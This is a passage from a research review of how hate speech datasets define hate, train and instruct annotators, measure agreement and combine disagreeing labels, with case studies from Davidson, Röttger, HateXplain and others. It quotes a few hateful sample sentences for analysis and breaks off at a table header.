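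The researchers say this definition resembles community standards such as Facebook's, and it is much closer to them than the other two research definitions are. But Facebook's 2015 standard covered content that "directly attacks" people, while this definition adds indirect attacks. It also gives immigration status the same protection as race, whereas Facebook's policy staff were still treating immigration status as only partly protected in January 2019.

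Kiela and colleagues rejected the three-way choice between hateful, offensive and normal because they thought it made the boundary between the first two "murky" and the result less useful for deciding what to do with a post. Their annotators had only two final labels, so an insult that did not meet the definition went into the same category as a harmless post. This suits a company deciding whether to remove a post, but is less helpful to a researcher who wants to know why a classifier confuses rudeness with hate.

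The annotation was also more careful. Annotators from a professional annotation company had four hours of training on the definition and three trial runs with feedback. Experts reviewed memes on which the annotators seriously disagreed. Even so, agreement between annotators (kappa) was only 0.68, and a fresh set of trained annotators matched the final labels on only 84.7% of the test memes. The team had deliberately made the task hard by removing memes with slurs, because the text alone would show that they were hateful, and by adding harmless near-copies of hateful memes with a different image or caption.

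### "Migrants are filthy"

The sentence "migrants are filthy" gets different verdicts under these rules.

| Rule | Are migrants covered? | Does "filthy" qualify? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2016 | Only if the reader counts them under national origin | Perhaps, as a direct attack | Unclear, probably allowed |
| Facebook's moderator rules | Partly | No | Allowed |
| Davidson and colleagues | Yes, as a group | Yes, as an insult | Hate speech |
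| Waseem and Hovy | Yes, as a minority | Yes, as a negative stereotype | Hate speech, under "racist" |
| Kiela and colleagues | Yes, by immigration status | Perhaps, as a statement of inferiority | Unclear, probably hateful |

Twitter's rule is hard to apply because migrants come from every country, so the word "migrants" does not name a national origin. A reviewer might still decide that the writer had a particular nationality in mind. Facebook's moderator rules are clearest, because they included this word as an example of what users could call migrants. The definition used by Davidson and colleagues leads to the opposite verdict, although they cited Facebook's public policy as one of their sources.

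Small changes to the sentence have different effects under different rules. If the writer says "filth" instead of "filthy", Facebook's reviewers must remove the post, and it becomes clearly hateful under the memes definition, which counts comparisons with non-human things as dehumanising. If it is about Mexicans, it names a national origin, which both platforms protected. If it is about landlords, it remains hate speech only under the definition without a list.

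Annotators might not follow these verdicts in practice. CrowdFlower workers could have labelled the sentence "offensive", as they did many insults to women. They chose "hate speech" for a harsher tweet, which said only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to live in the United States and called everyone else "foreign filth". The classifier labelled that tweet "neither". Davidson and colleagues explain that it contains a negative word but no slur against a particular group.

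The search terms also limited which tweets were labelled. The tweet "Migrants are filthy" would have reached the CrowdFlower workers only if it contained a term from the Hatebase list. Waseem and Hovy searched for "immigrant", which would probably have missed "migrants".

### How typical are these choices?

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and recorded how each team defined, collected and labelled hate speech. The survey included datasets of offensive language, harassment and cyberbullying.

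| Choice | Datasets | Share of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted an earlier definition | 71 | 53% |
| Wrote their own definition | 41 | 30% |
| Reported no definition | 23 | 17% |
| Took posts from Twitter | 70 | 52% |
| Searched by keyword | 73 | 54% |
| Used a simple majority vote | 48 | 36% |
| Used crowdsourcing | 29 | 21% |
| Did not report annotators' demographics | 78 | 58% |

Davidson and colleagues collected tweets by keyword search, the most common source and method. Like most teams, they gave no details of their annotators' backgrounds. They also wrote their own definition and hired crowd workers, which were less common choices. Annotator training, which Facebook's researchers arranged, is rarer still. Wang and colleagues found training for new annotators in only 13 datasets, and about half of all teams reported no clear quality checks.

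Datasets specifically about hate speech rarely left out the protected categories. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) compared 20 English datasets and found only two whose definitions did not specify target groups, one of them the dataset of Davidson and colleagues. In the 2025 survey, only 60% of the reported definitions named a basis for the hate, probably because the survey covered a broader selection of datasets, and a dataset of general rudeness needs no list of groups.

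Khurana and colleagues, who include specialists in law and communication, propose five points for anyone writing a definition to settle:

1. **Target groups.** Which traits or groups are covered?
2. **Dominance.** Are powerful groups protected too, perhaps only against more serious attacks?
3. **The speaker.** Does it matter who is speaking, for instance a member of the group or a politician?
4. **The reference to the group.** What in the text connects the abuse with the group: a slur, a stereotype or a group characteristic?
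5. **Possible consequences.** Must the text be liable to incite violence or hatred, or is an insult enough?

The fourth point separates abuse of a person because they belong to a group from abuse of a person who happens to belong to one. Under these criteria, "They should lock you up!" is threatening but not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group. Adding a slur for that group would make it hate speech. Many definitions are vague about this link between abuse and group membership, and none of the 20 datasets took the speaker into account.

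Researchers may leave part of a definition open on purpose. If they want to learn which groups people regard as victims of hate speech, for example, they can't give annotators a list of groups. Researchers call it descriptive annotation when annotators give their own view, and prescriptive annotation when they apply a given rule. Khurana and colleagues classify the 2017 definition as unintentionally descriptive, because it was meant to produce consistent labels for training a classifier but left workers to choose the groups. They warn that such vague guidelines can also lead to biased models.

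Wang and colleagues are more sceptical about better definitions. They argue that every definition of hate speech is what the sociologist Max Weber called an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified picture that brings out what an observer finds important. They therefore want researchers to document their values and assumptions instead of seeking completeness. The two proposals are compatible, since both tie the definition to the purpose of the dataset. But a list of protected categories would have helped a CrowdFlower worker decide how to label an insult to landlords, and documentation alone would not have.

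### Definitions change when researchers reuse them

More than half of the teams adopt an earlier definition, so it matters whether they copy it accurately. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a dataset of Arabic memes, takes its definition from Facebook's memes dataset and keeps the list of characteristics and the exception for attacks on terrorist groups. It lists mockery of a hate crime as a kind of attack, a change that barely alters the meaning.

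A similar step introduced an error in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025). The study's instructions to a model include a version of the same definition that mistakenly lists "mocking hate crime or evoking pain from historical figures" as a characteristic, after disability and disease. Read literally, the definition protects people who mock hate crimes. A human reader would probably infer the intended rule, and a model might still apply it, but the text no longer states it.

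Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) altered the 2017 definition more seriously in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, a study of how well language models follow user-supplied definitions. In their version, hate speech insults members of a group "based on attributes such as race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability, or gender". They attribute this version to Davidson and colleagues, whose definition contains no such list, and classify it as narrow because it requires attacks on identity. The list is a sensible addition and brings the definition closer to the platform policies behind it, but the annotators had already labelled the tweets without it. The list includes gender, but the annotators had tended to label sexist insults as merely offensive. A model that follows the new wording faithfully will therefore disagree with some of their labels, and the test will count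 those answers as errors.

HateXplain (2021) is a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation. Its creators adopted the labels hate speech, offensive and normal from the 2017 study but did not publish their annotation instructions. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026), a comparison of models for moderating hate speech, therefore used a paraphrase of the 2017 definition and called it a "working proxy".

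Borrowing the 2017 definition was reasonable, but it differs from HateXplain's on target groups. Khurana and colleagues record that the 2017 definition specified none, while HateXplain specified its target groups and was the only one of their 20 datasets to mention Caucasians. If a model and HateXplain's labels disagree about an insult to white people, the model may have misapplied the borrowed definition, or HateXplain's annotators may have followed different instructions.

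## Do annotators agree more when they are shown the policy?

The 2017 definition left annotators to decide which groups counted. In 2016, Ross and colleagues had tested an alternative, showing annotators Twitter's own rule on hateful conduct. The rule changed some answers, but people who read it agreed no more consistently than people who did not. Later experiments found that detailed guidelines can raise agreement a great deal, though not for every kind of post.

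### Twitter's rule above every tweet

Ross and colleagues collected 13,766 tweets from February and March 2016, using ten hashtags that lend themselves to insults, such as #RefugeesNotWelcome and #AsylantenInvasion. They dropped one hashtag that brought in abuse unrelated to refugees. They also removed near-duplicates, tweets with links or pictures, and, after reading the rest, any that were hard to understand. This left 541 German tweets.

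Six researchers first labelled the tweets themselves, working in changing pairs that each judged a different part of the collection. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was only 0.38, although all six knew the published definitions. (The paper gives the number of tweets in this round as 469 in one place and 541 in another.) After discussing their disagreements, they concluded that the definitions were ambiguous and that the answers also depended on a person's cultural background and sensibilities.

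For the main experiment, 56 people each judged 20 of the tweets online. Ross and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to a survey that showed Twitter's rule at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 to a survey with no definition. Everyone answered whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | With Twitter's rule | No definition | p |
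|---|---|---|---|
| Called the tweet hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Wanted it banned | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the rule had no effect. Only the difference in bans is statistically significant. People who read the rule wanted to ban almost twice as many tweets, but they found the tweets no more offensive.

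Participants who saw no definition distinguished between hate speech and speech that Twitter should ban. In more than half of the cases where they called a tweet hate speech, they did not want it banned. Among participants who were shown Twitter's rule, the two answers differed in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues infer that these participants partly adjusted their own opinion to fit the definition. A simpler explanation is that the rule, which begins "You may not", already lists what Twitter bans, so a person who has just decided that a tweet breaks it has little reason to say the tweet should stay up. A neutral definition of hate speech might not have had this effect.

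Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across both groups and all three questions, and it was not consistently higher in the group shown the rule. If about a third of the answers are "hate speech", an alpha in this range means two participants disagree on 31% to 36% of tweets.

Yet the two groups ranked the tweets very similarly. Ross and colleagues found a correlation of 0.895 between the shares of each group that called a tweet hate speech. Alpha can still be low because it measures agreement between individuals, while the correlation compares group averages. Suppose 60% of each group call a tweet hate speech. The groups then match exactly, but two people picked at random will give different answers 48% of the time. Asking dozens of people would therefore produce a fairly stable ranking of tweets, even though any one annotator's answer would depend partly on chance.

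With groups of 25 and 31 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in agreement, so it doesn't show that definitions never help. The definition was also not the only difference between the surveys, since one group judged by the rule and the other gave their own opinions. A rule that specified whether refugees were protected might have produced more agreement.

A much larger experiment on media bias points to the same conclusion. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 Americans rate news articles for bias, using definitions that differed in content and length. The content affected the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 6, biased language was rated 3.77 on average when the definition was about word choice and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. But people who had read the same definition still disagreed about the same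 article. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.35 with short definitions and 0.40 with long ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The long definitions added explanation and examples of the same idea, but no rules for difficult cases.

### Asking for a judgment or an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset builders should choose in advance between descriptive annotation, which records annotators' own views, and prescriptive annotation, which has them apply a given rule. If two annotators disagree in a prescriptive project, either one of them has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the researchers can correct the label or rewrite the rule. In a descriptive project, the disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to record, so low agreement isn't a sign of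 poor work. However, the researchers can't easily tell a sincere difference of opinion from a careless mistake.

Annotation for a platform policy should be prescriptive, because the company has already decided what it forbids and needs a classifier that applies this decision consistently, not one that predicts what a typical user finds hateful. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation. A company can still use descriptive labels, for instance to find out whether users would accept its decisions, but that may require dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each post.

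Many datasets fall between asking annotators to apply a rule and asking for their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues could not clearly place Davidson and colleagues' 2017 dataset in either group, because its definition depends partly on what annotators think a writer intended. They had the same difficulty with Waseem and Hovy's checklist, which asks annotators to decide, for example, whether a hashtag is "problematic". The resulting labels mix the rule with the annotators' opinions, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

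Prescriptive annotation requires someone to choose the single view that every annotator applies. Röttger and colleagues warn that this can shut out the views of marginalised people if they have no part in writing the guidelines. But outsiders can at least read written guidelines and object to them.

### Full guidelines against a short definition

Röttger and colleagues then tested how much the instructions matter. They took 200 tweets from the 2017 dataset on which the original annotators had split two to one, half with a majority for "hateful" and half with a majority against. Sixty people in the United Kingdom, in three groups of 20, labelled all of them. The first group gave its own opinion. The second had a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one, with women as the only example of such a group. The third had detailed guidelines.

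| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The first two groups resemble the two surveys of Ross and colleagues, and again a short definition did not raise agreement. People who read the definition also disagreed about much the same tweets as people who gave their own opinion, which suggests that they too were mostly following their own views. Only the detailed guidelines raised agreement. The increase can't be explained merely by annotators choosing one label more often, because the figures imply that chance agreement was similar in all three groups, at 67% to 71%.

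This is strong evidence for detailed guidelines, since the second and third groups answered the same question about the same tweets. But it comes from only 200 tweets, and Röttger and colleagues measured whether annotators agreed with each other, not whether they applied the guidelines correctly, so twenty people who misread a rule in the same way would also score well.

Agreement was even higher in *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017), where a smaller team of two annotators discussed the task and practised before labelling 648 comments on Fox News stories. Their kappa was 0.98, which the researchers attribute to the discussion. But two people who talk a task through can settle on habits that aren't in the written guidelines, so someone who had only the guidelines might not reproduce their labels.

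Shahi and Majchrzak (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data In English and German*, report a kappa of 0.86 for YouTube comments. They studied the definitions used by Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and others, then wrote their own, which lists protected traits with examples of each. Three computer science graduates applied it after a trial round. The kappa may overstate agreement, because the researchers selected about 8,500 comments and ended up with 7,952 without explaining the difference. Leaving out disputed comments would have raised kappa.

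Training does not always achieve so much. Facebook's trained annotators reached an agreement of only 0.68 on a set of deliberately difficult memes. Annotators can also agree on the verdict without agreeing on the reason for it. In *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a study of Persian hate speech, two annotators with written definitions had a kappa of 0.743 when they first sorted posts into broad categories. On a scale where 100 means identical answers, they scored 82.0 for which group a post targeted but only 66.3 for which aspect of identity it attacked. Platforms list the aspects of identity they protect, so this disagreement would matter if the annotators chose different aspects and the policy protected only one of them.

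### Drilling annotators for a day of Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined long guidelines with repeated practice in *HATEDAY*. They drew random samples from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. For each sample, they hired three annotators to label every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

The three annotators each practised by labelling 100 posts from existing hate speech datasets, repeating the exercise until their agreement reached an alpha of 0.7. Each then labelled 20,000 tweets. All three chose the same label for 93.4% of the tweets, and two of the three agreed on another 6.4%.

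*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger audit of tweets from the same day, reports agreement on 540,000 tweets. The guidelines followed Twitter's policy of the time, and each sample again had three annotators. The researchers hid four known examples, two of them hate speech, in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and sent back the whole batch if an annotator missed any. Even so, kappa across the three labels was only 0.50.

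Part of the drop from 0.7 to 0.50 comes from the difference in the tweets. The practice posts came from datasets that researchers had built to contain hate, while almost every tweet on an ordinary day is neutral. The HateDay figures mean that any two annotators agreed on about 95.5% of tweets. If agreement in the audit was similar, a kappa of 0.50 implies that they would have agreed on about 91% by chance alone. The annotators disagreed half as often as they would have by chance, but most of their agreement was on tweets that were clearly not hateful.

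The practice procedure may also have made the annotators seem better prepared than they were. A team that repeats a 100-post test until it passes will sometimes pass by luck or because it has become used to that kind of post. The hidden examples could identify annotators who had stopped paying attention, but not attentive annotators who had a different threshold for hate speech.

Agreement also varied between samples, from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. It was 0.42 for English tweets from around the world and 0.64 for tweets from the United States. With only three annotators per sample, it's impossible to tell whether the annotators or the tweets caused the differences.

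After the annotators voted, the first author checked every tweet that at least one of them had labelled as hate and corrected the label where necessary. This made the final labels more consistent, but every hate label in the dataset depends on one person's reading of the policy.

Even perfect agreement would not show that annotators had applied Twitter's policy. HateDay gives "Greens are vermin" as an example of a hateful tweet, and up to two-thirds of the hate in its German sample targeted political groups. The later audit's guidelines defined protected groups by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, which does not cover supporters of a party. Three careful annotators could all label that tweet hateful under HateDay's guidelines and merely offensive under the audit's.

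### Which disagreements can a rule settle?

In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) studied why crowd workers disagreed about whether 2,574 tweets were offensive. The tweets were about COVID-19, the US presidential elections and Black Lives Matter. Five workers had labelled each tweet, and at least one had dissented. A linguist then judged the most likely reason for the disagreement.

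| Main reason for the disagreement | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' own views and sensitivities | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguous wording, such as sarcasm | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Careless work | 12 | 0.5% |

These numbers are rough. The linguist could not ask the workers why they had chosen their labels, and about 40% of the tweets had more than one likely cause. A second linguist who checked 200 tweets agreed only moderately with the first, with a kappa of 0.59. Strict quality checks when the dataset was made also partly explain the small number of careless errors. Still, the table gives an idea of how much a better rule could help.

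Rules can help most with the largest group of disputed tweets. One of these tweets said that a second wave of COVID-19 was "about to be a bitch". Some annotators presumably objected to the word and others saw it as ordinary swearing. A guideline that profanity without a target is not hate speech settles this, whatever an annotator thinks of swearing. Another tweet called Black Lives Matter a terrorist organisation. Annotators' politics will affect how they react to that, but they can check a list of protected categories to see whether a political movement is covered.

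Severity is harder to define in a guideline. Khurana and colleagues compare "Throw tomatoes at them!" with "Gun them down!". Both call for violence, and a guideline can use them as examples of what to allow and what to forbid. But some posts will always fall between the two, and annotators will place them differently. Even courts do not interpret hate speech laws in a fully predictable way. Much of the disagreement is about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that this distinction accounts for 42.6% of all disagreement in HateXplain.

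An annotator may know the rule perfectly but not know the writer's intention, which the rule can depend on. Facebook, for example, allowed users to repeat hate speech in order to condemn it, but an annotator who sees only a quoted insult can't tell whether the writer condemns it or agrees with it. Sarcasm raises the same difficulty. A longer explanation of the exception would not help, since the annotators already agree on what it is.

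Sometimes the fact an annotator needs is in the surrounding conversation. One of the Fox News comments read "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa", misspelt Spanish for "no work, no beer". It looks like a harmless joke on its own, but it was posted under a story about work requirements for food stamps, where it implied that Latino immigrants were living off public benefits. An annotator who hadn't seen the story would not reach that reading, even with a general rule about stereotypes.

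In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), crowd workers labelled the same 8,018 tweets with and without the preceding messages, under identical guidelines. They labelled 18% abusive when they saw only the tweet and 10% when they also saw the earlier messages. Most of the labels that changed went from abusive to not abusive.

Seeing the earlier comment in a conversation can also change how annotators label a reply. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) compared labels for 6,846 replies when annotators could and couldn't see the comment each one answered. Of the replies they labeled hateful after reading both, 34% were labeled "neutral" when the earlier comment was hidden. Of those they labeled as opposing hate, 19% were labeled "hate" without the earlier comment. Some labels would have changed in any second round, but this many changes are hard to explain by chance alone,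 since 82% of neutral replies kept their label.

The remedy for such cases is to show annotators more of the conversation. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022) report in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* that this improves their labels. Davidson and colleagues instead told their workers to think about the context in which a tweet might appear. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) warns that such instructions can make the task more subjective. Two workers can imagine different conversations around the same tweet. A guideline that told annotators to label every doubtful reply as not hateful would make them agree more often, but it would not help them understand what the writer meant.

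## Which annotators disagree, and what does a majority vote discard?

Sandri and colleagues traced about two-thirds of their disputed tweets mainly to annotators' own views and sensitivities. A majority vote cancels most random differences, but some of these are systematic. People with certain politics or beliefs about race tend to label the same kinds of post differently from everyone else, so the majority label depends partly on who was hired.

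### Amateurs and experts

Waseem, who had co-written the eleven-point checklist, compared two kinds of annotator in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016). The experts were feminist and anti-racist activists, and the amateurs were CrowdFlower workers. The amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than the experts did, according to the summary in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs.

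The activists saw less hate than the crowd workers did, though one might have expected them to see more. Perhaps people who know the subject are better at recognising harmless uses of offensive words. But the activists differed from the crowd workers in politics as well as knowledge, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered.

Experts also disagree with one another. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites a kappa of only 0.46 between two content moderators who judged the same comments. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Those cases cover every kind of rule-breaking, so the rate for hate speech alone could be higher or lower.

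### Beliefs about race

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on beliefs. The study asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five of the posts, including a question about why there is no white history month, were anti-Black but contained no swearing or slurs. The participants then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. One set of questions, which the researchers call a scale of racist beliefs, measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

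| Annotator's characteristic | Correlation with "offensive" ratings | Correlation with "racist" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |

These correlations are for the anti-Black posts. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in ratings associated with each annotator characteristic, so racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in "racist" ratings. The annotator's own race mattered much less. On average, Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59. Their ratings for racism did not differ significantly.

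The correlations probably overstate how well beliefs predict a single label. They use each participant's average rating over five posts, which smooths out quirks in the individual ratings. The beliefs scale also overlaps with the posts. One post plays down anti-Black racism, and someone who agrees with it will score high on the scale and see nothing racist in it.

A second study came closer to ordinary annotation. Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings for each post. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings for offensiveness and racism, and both results were statistically significant. (Conservative annotators also rated posts in African American English as more offensive.)

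The researchers in both studies gave no definition because they wanted participants' own views. The results show what views annotators bring to the task, but not how much those views would still affect their labels under a detailed rule. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but that experiment did not measure annotators' beliefs.

### Ideology in the 2024 US election

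Politics had a different effect in a dataset of posts about the 2024 US presidential election. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) hired 34 American crowd workers to label 1,000 posts, with three workers labeling each post. Workers further to the political right were more likely to label a post as hate speech. The rank correlation was about 0.14, and Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.17.

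This is consistent with the finding about anti-Black posts, because the workers judged different material under a different definition. The election study's definition of hate speech included false statements that damage a person's reputation. A conservative worker could therefore label a false accusation against Donald Trump as hate speech, though it would not be hate speech under either platform's 2016 policy.

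The evidence is also thin. Only six of the 34 workers called themselves conservative or very conservative. If they each labeled the average of 88 posts, they supplied roughly 530 of the 3,000 judgments, and one or two unusually strict people could have produced much of the effect. The statistical tests treat all 3,000 judgments as independent, so the reported p value, below 0.001, overstates the strength of the evidence. Agreement on hate speech was poor among all 34 workers, with an alpha of 0.18.

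Larger datasets suggest that a broad trait explains little on its own. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets with a method that allows for some annotators being stricter, and some posts worse, than others. In one dataset of hate speech and one of offensive language, no single trait such as age, gender or race had a clear effect, but combinations of traits did. Older annotators gave lower hate ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, a difference that a comparison by age alone would hide.

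Maurer and colleagues also split the annotators of a third dataset at random into two similar halves, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. A pattern found in one group of annotators may therefore not hold in another, especially if the first group included only six conservatives.

### One post and three annotators

Suppose three annotators read a post, and one labels it "hate speech" while the other two label it "offensive". Which of these answers the dataset keeps depends on how its makers combine them.

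| Method | What the dataset keeps |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Offensive |
| Soft label | Hate speech 1/3, offensive 2/3, neither 0 |
| Individual labels | Annotator 1: hate speech; annotators 2 and 3: offensive |

If one annotator labels a post hate speech and most others don't, a majority vote discards that annotator's answer. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, but not who chose which. Only individual labels let a researcher check whether the annotator who disagreed calls nearly everything hate speech, or belongs to the group that the post insults.

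The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is a collection of social media comments. According to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), its annotators answered ten graded questions about each comment. Its makers combined the answers into a continuous scale that corrects for how strict each annotator tends to be, so an unusually strict annotator's answers move a comment's score less.

Majority labels also depend on the luck of the draw. Let p be the share of all available annotators who would call the post hate speech, and assume that the rest would call it offensive. If the dataset makers pick three annotators at random, the chance that at least two say "hate speech" is

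p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Share who would say "hate speech" | Chance that the majority label is "hate speech" |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 90% |

A majority vote favours the larger side, which is useful if the smaller side is mistaken. When three annotators apply a clear rule and each gets a post right 80% of the time, voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. But if a post contains a coded insult that only members of the targeted group recognise, and they make up 20% of the annotator pool, the vote will discard the correct answer about nine times out of ten. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein made this argument in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), for statements about groups that are a minority among the annotators.

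Keeping individual labels does not fully solve the problem when there are only three. Even if 60% of all annotators would call our post hate speech, only one in a group of three would do so, as here, 29% of the time. The soft label would then be one third instead of 60%.

### What happened when researchers kept the split

The HateXplain dataset was published with all three annotators' labels for each post, so *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a June 2026 analysis, could examine the disagreements behind the majority labels. Annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. In 405 of these (42.6%), they disagreed only over whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive". These disputes matter to a platform that removes hate speech but tolerates offensive language, because one changed vote can decide whether a post stays up.

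The analysis describes 42.6% as a concentration at this border but does not report how many disputes fell between "offensive" and "normal", so it's unclear how unusual the figure is. Annotators disagreed on 68% of posts with the majority label "offensive", compared with 51% for "hate speech" and 36% for "normal". Some of that gap is expected, since "offensive" is the middle category and dissenting annotators can choose a label on either side of it.

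The researchers then trained the same language model, BERT, in three ways. They describe all three as attempted remedies, although the first, training on majority labels, is the ordinary method. The second used soft labels, and the third learned to predict each of 106 annotators' labels separately, then averaged the 106 predictions to label a new post.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate annotators |
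|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputes between hate speech and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on the hate/offensive border | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Neither alternative closed the gap between unanimous and disputed posts, and imitating each annotator separately widened it. The only improvement was that the model that imitated annotators made its wrong predictions with less confidence.

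This is weaker evidence against the alternatives than it seems. The researchers scored all three models against the majority label, so a model that correctly predicted a dissenting annotator's answer was marked wrong. Averaging the 106 predictions also merged the separate views again, as the researchers concede. The alternatives are meant to predict the spread of answers or a particular annotator's answer, but the experiment measured only how well they predict the majority label, at which they did no better.

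Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of these disputes. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that led to their decision. In the same analysis, annotators who chose different labels for the disputed posts at the border highlighted much the same words. Their average overlap was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for annotators who chose the same label. They drew the line in different places, perhaps because their values differ or because nobody told them where it was. Outsiders can't tell which, because HateXplain's instructions are unpublished.

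### Is disagreement information or error?

Researchers who favour "data perspectivism" treat disagreement as information. They argue that whether a post is hateful depends partly on the reader, and that a single label presents one group's judgment as a fact. They want models to predict the spread of answers or each annotator's answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) shows how a platform could use such a model. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes the system as predicting individual annotators' labels from the text, the annotator's identity and demographic traits. A moderator then chooses the make-up of a jury, for instance half women for a post that insults women, and the system combines the predictions for a jury with that make-up.

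Others favour prescriptive annotation, in which disagreement marks a mistake or a vague rule. A platform has to either keep a post or remove it, and users can fairly expect the same rule to apply whoever reviews it. Majority voting fits this view because it removes individual slips. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues defend it for their election posts by citing a theoretical result that the error rate falls exponentially as the number of annotators grows, but this holds only if annotators are reasonably reliable. If most of them share a mistake, as in the example of the coded insult, adding more annotators makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

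The two sides are partly answering different questions. "Is this post hateful?" may have no single correct answer, but "Does this post break Facebook's 2016 policy?" should usually have one, and a company needs the answer to the second. Jury learning still requires the company to set a policy, because somebody there has to decide who sits on the jury, and users would find that policy harder to understand than a list of protected categories. But when a written rule leaves a term such as "attack" undefined, annotators fill the gap with their own beliefs, and a majority vote turns the most common belief into the rule.

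A compromise is to improve the guidelines first and treat whatever disagreement remains as genuine. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers used about 50 trial samples to find missing rules, revised the guidelines and then had five people annotate each sample. They argue that unclear guidelines do not explain the remaining disagreement, because the five annotators all chose different labels for only about 1% of samples. This is a weak test, since five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time. Asking dissenters to explain their labels would be a better check, and *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) mentions earlier work that did this to separate errors from real differences in perspective.

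Models that predict individual annotators' views also do worse on the dissenters they are supposed to represent. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who often disagreed with the others. On a five-point scale, mean squared error was about 0.4 higher for an annotator whose level of disagreement was one standard deviation above average. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference. Lowmanstone and colleagues see this as a reason for dataset makers to work on guidelines that raise agreement. But careless annotators also disagree often and are hard to predict, so the result can't show how much of the problem comes from real minority views.

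### Do annotators' traits help to predict their labels?

If disagreement reflects the annotators' backgrounds, a model given those backgrounds should predict their labels better. Cai and Zafarani tested this in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (May 2026), mainly on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They split the data into training and test sets in 1,400 different ways. For each split, they trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the annotator's demographic traits.

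They compared the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful example above a random harmless one. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. As a control, they shuffled the traits among annotators. Their main example combines two kinds of data with two ways of using the traits. The data are favourable when annotators mostly agree on the training posts but often disagree on the test posts.

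| Data | Method | Text only | Shuffled traits | Real traits | Gain over text only |
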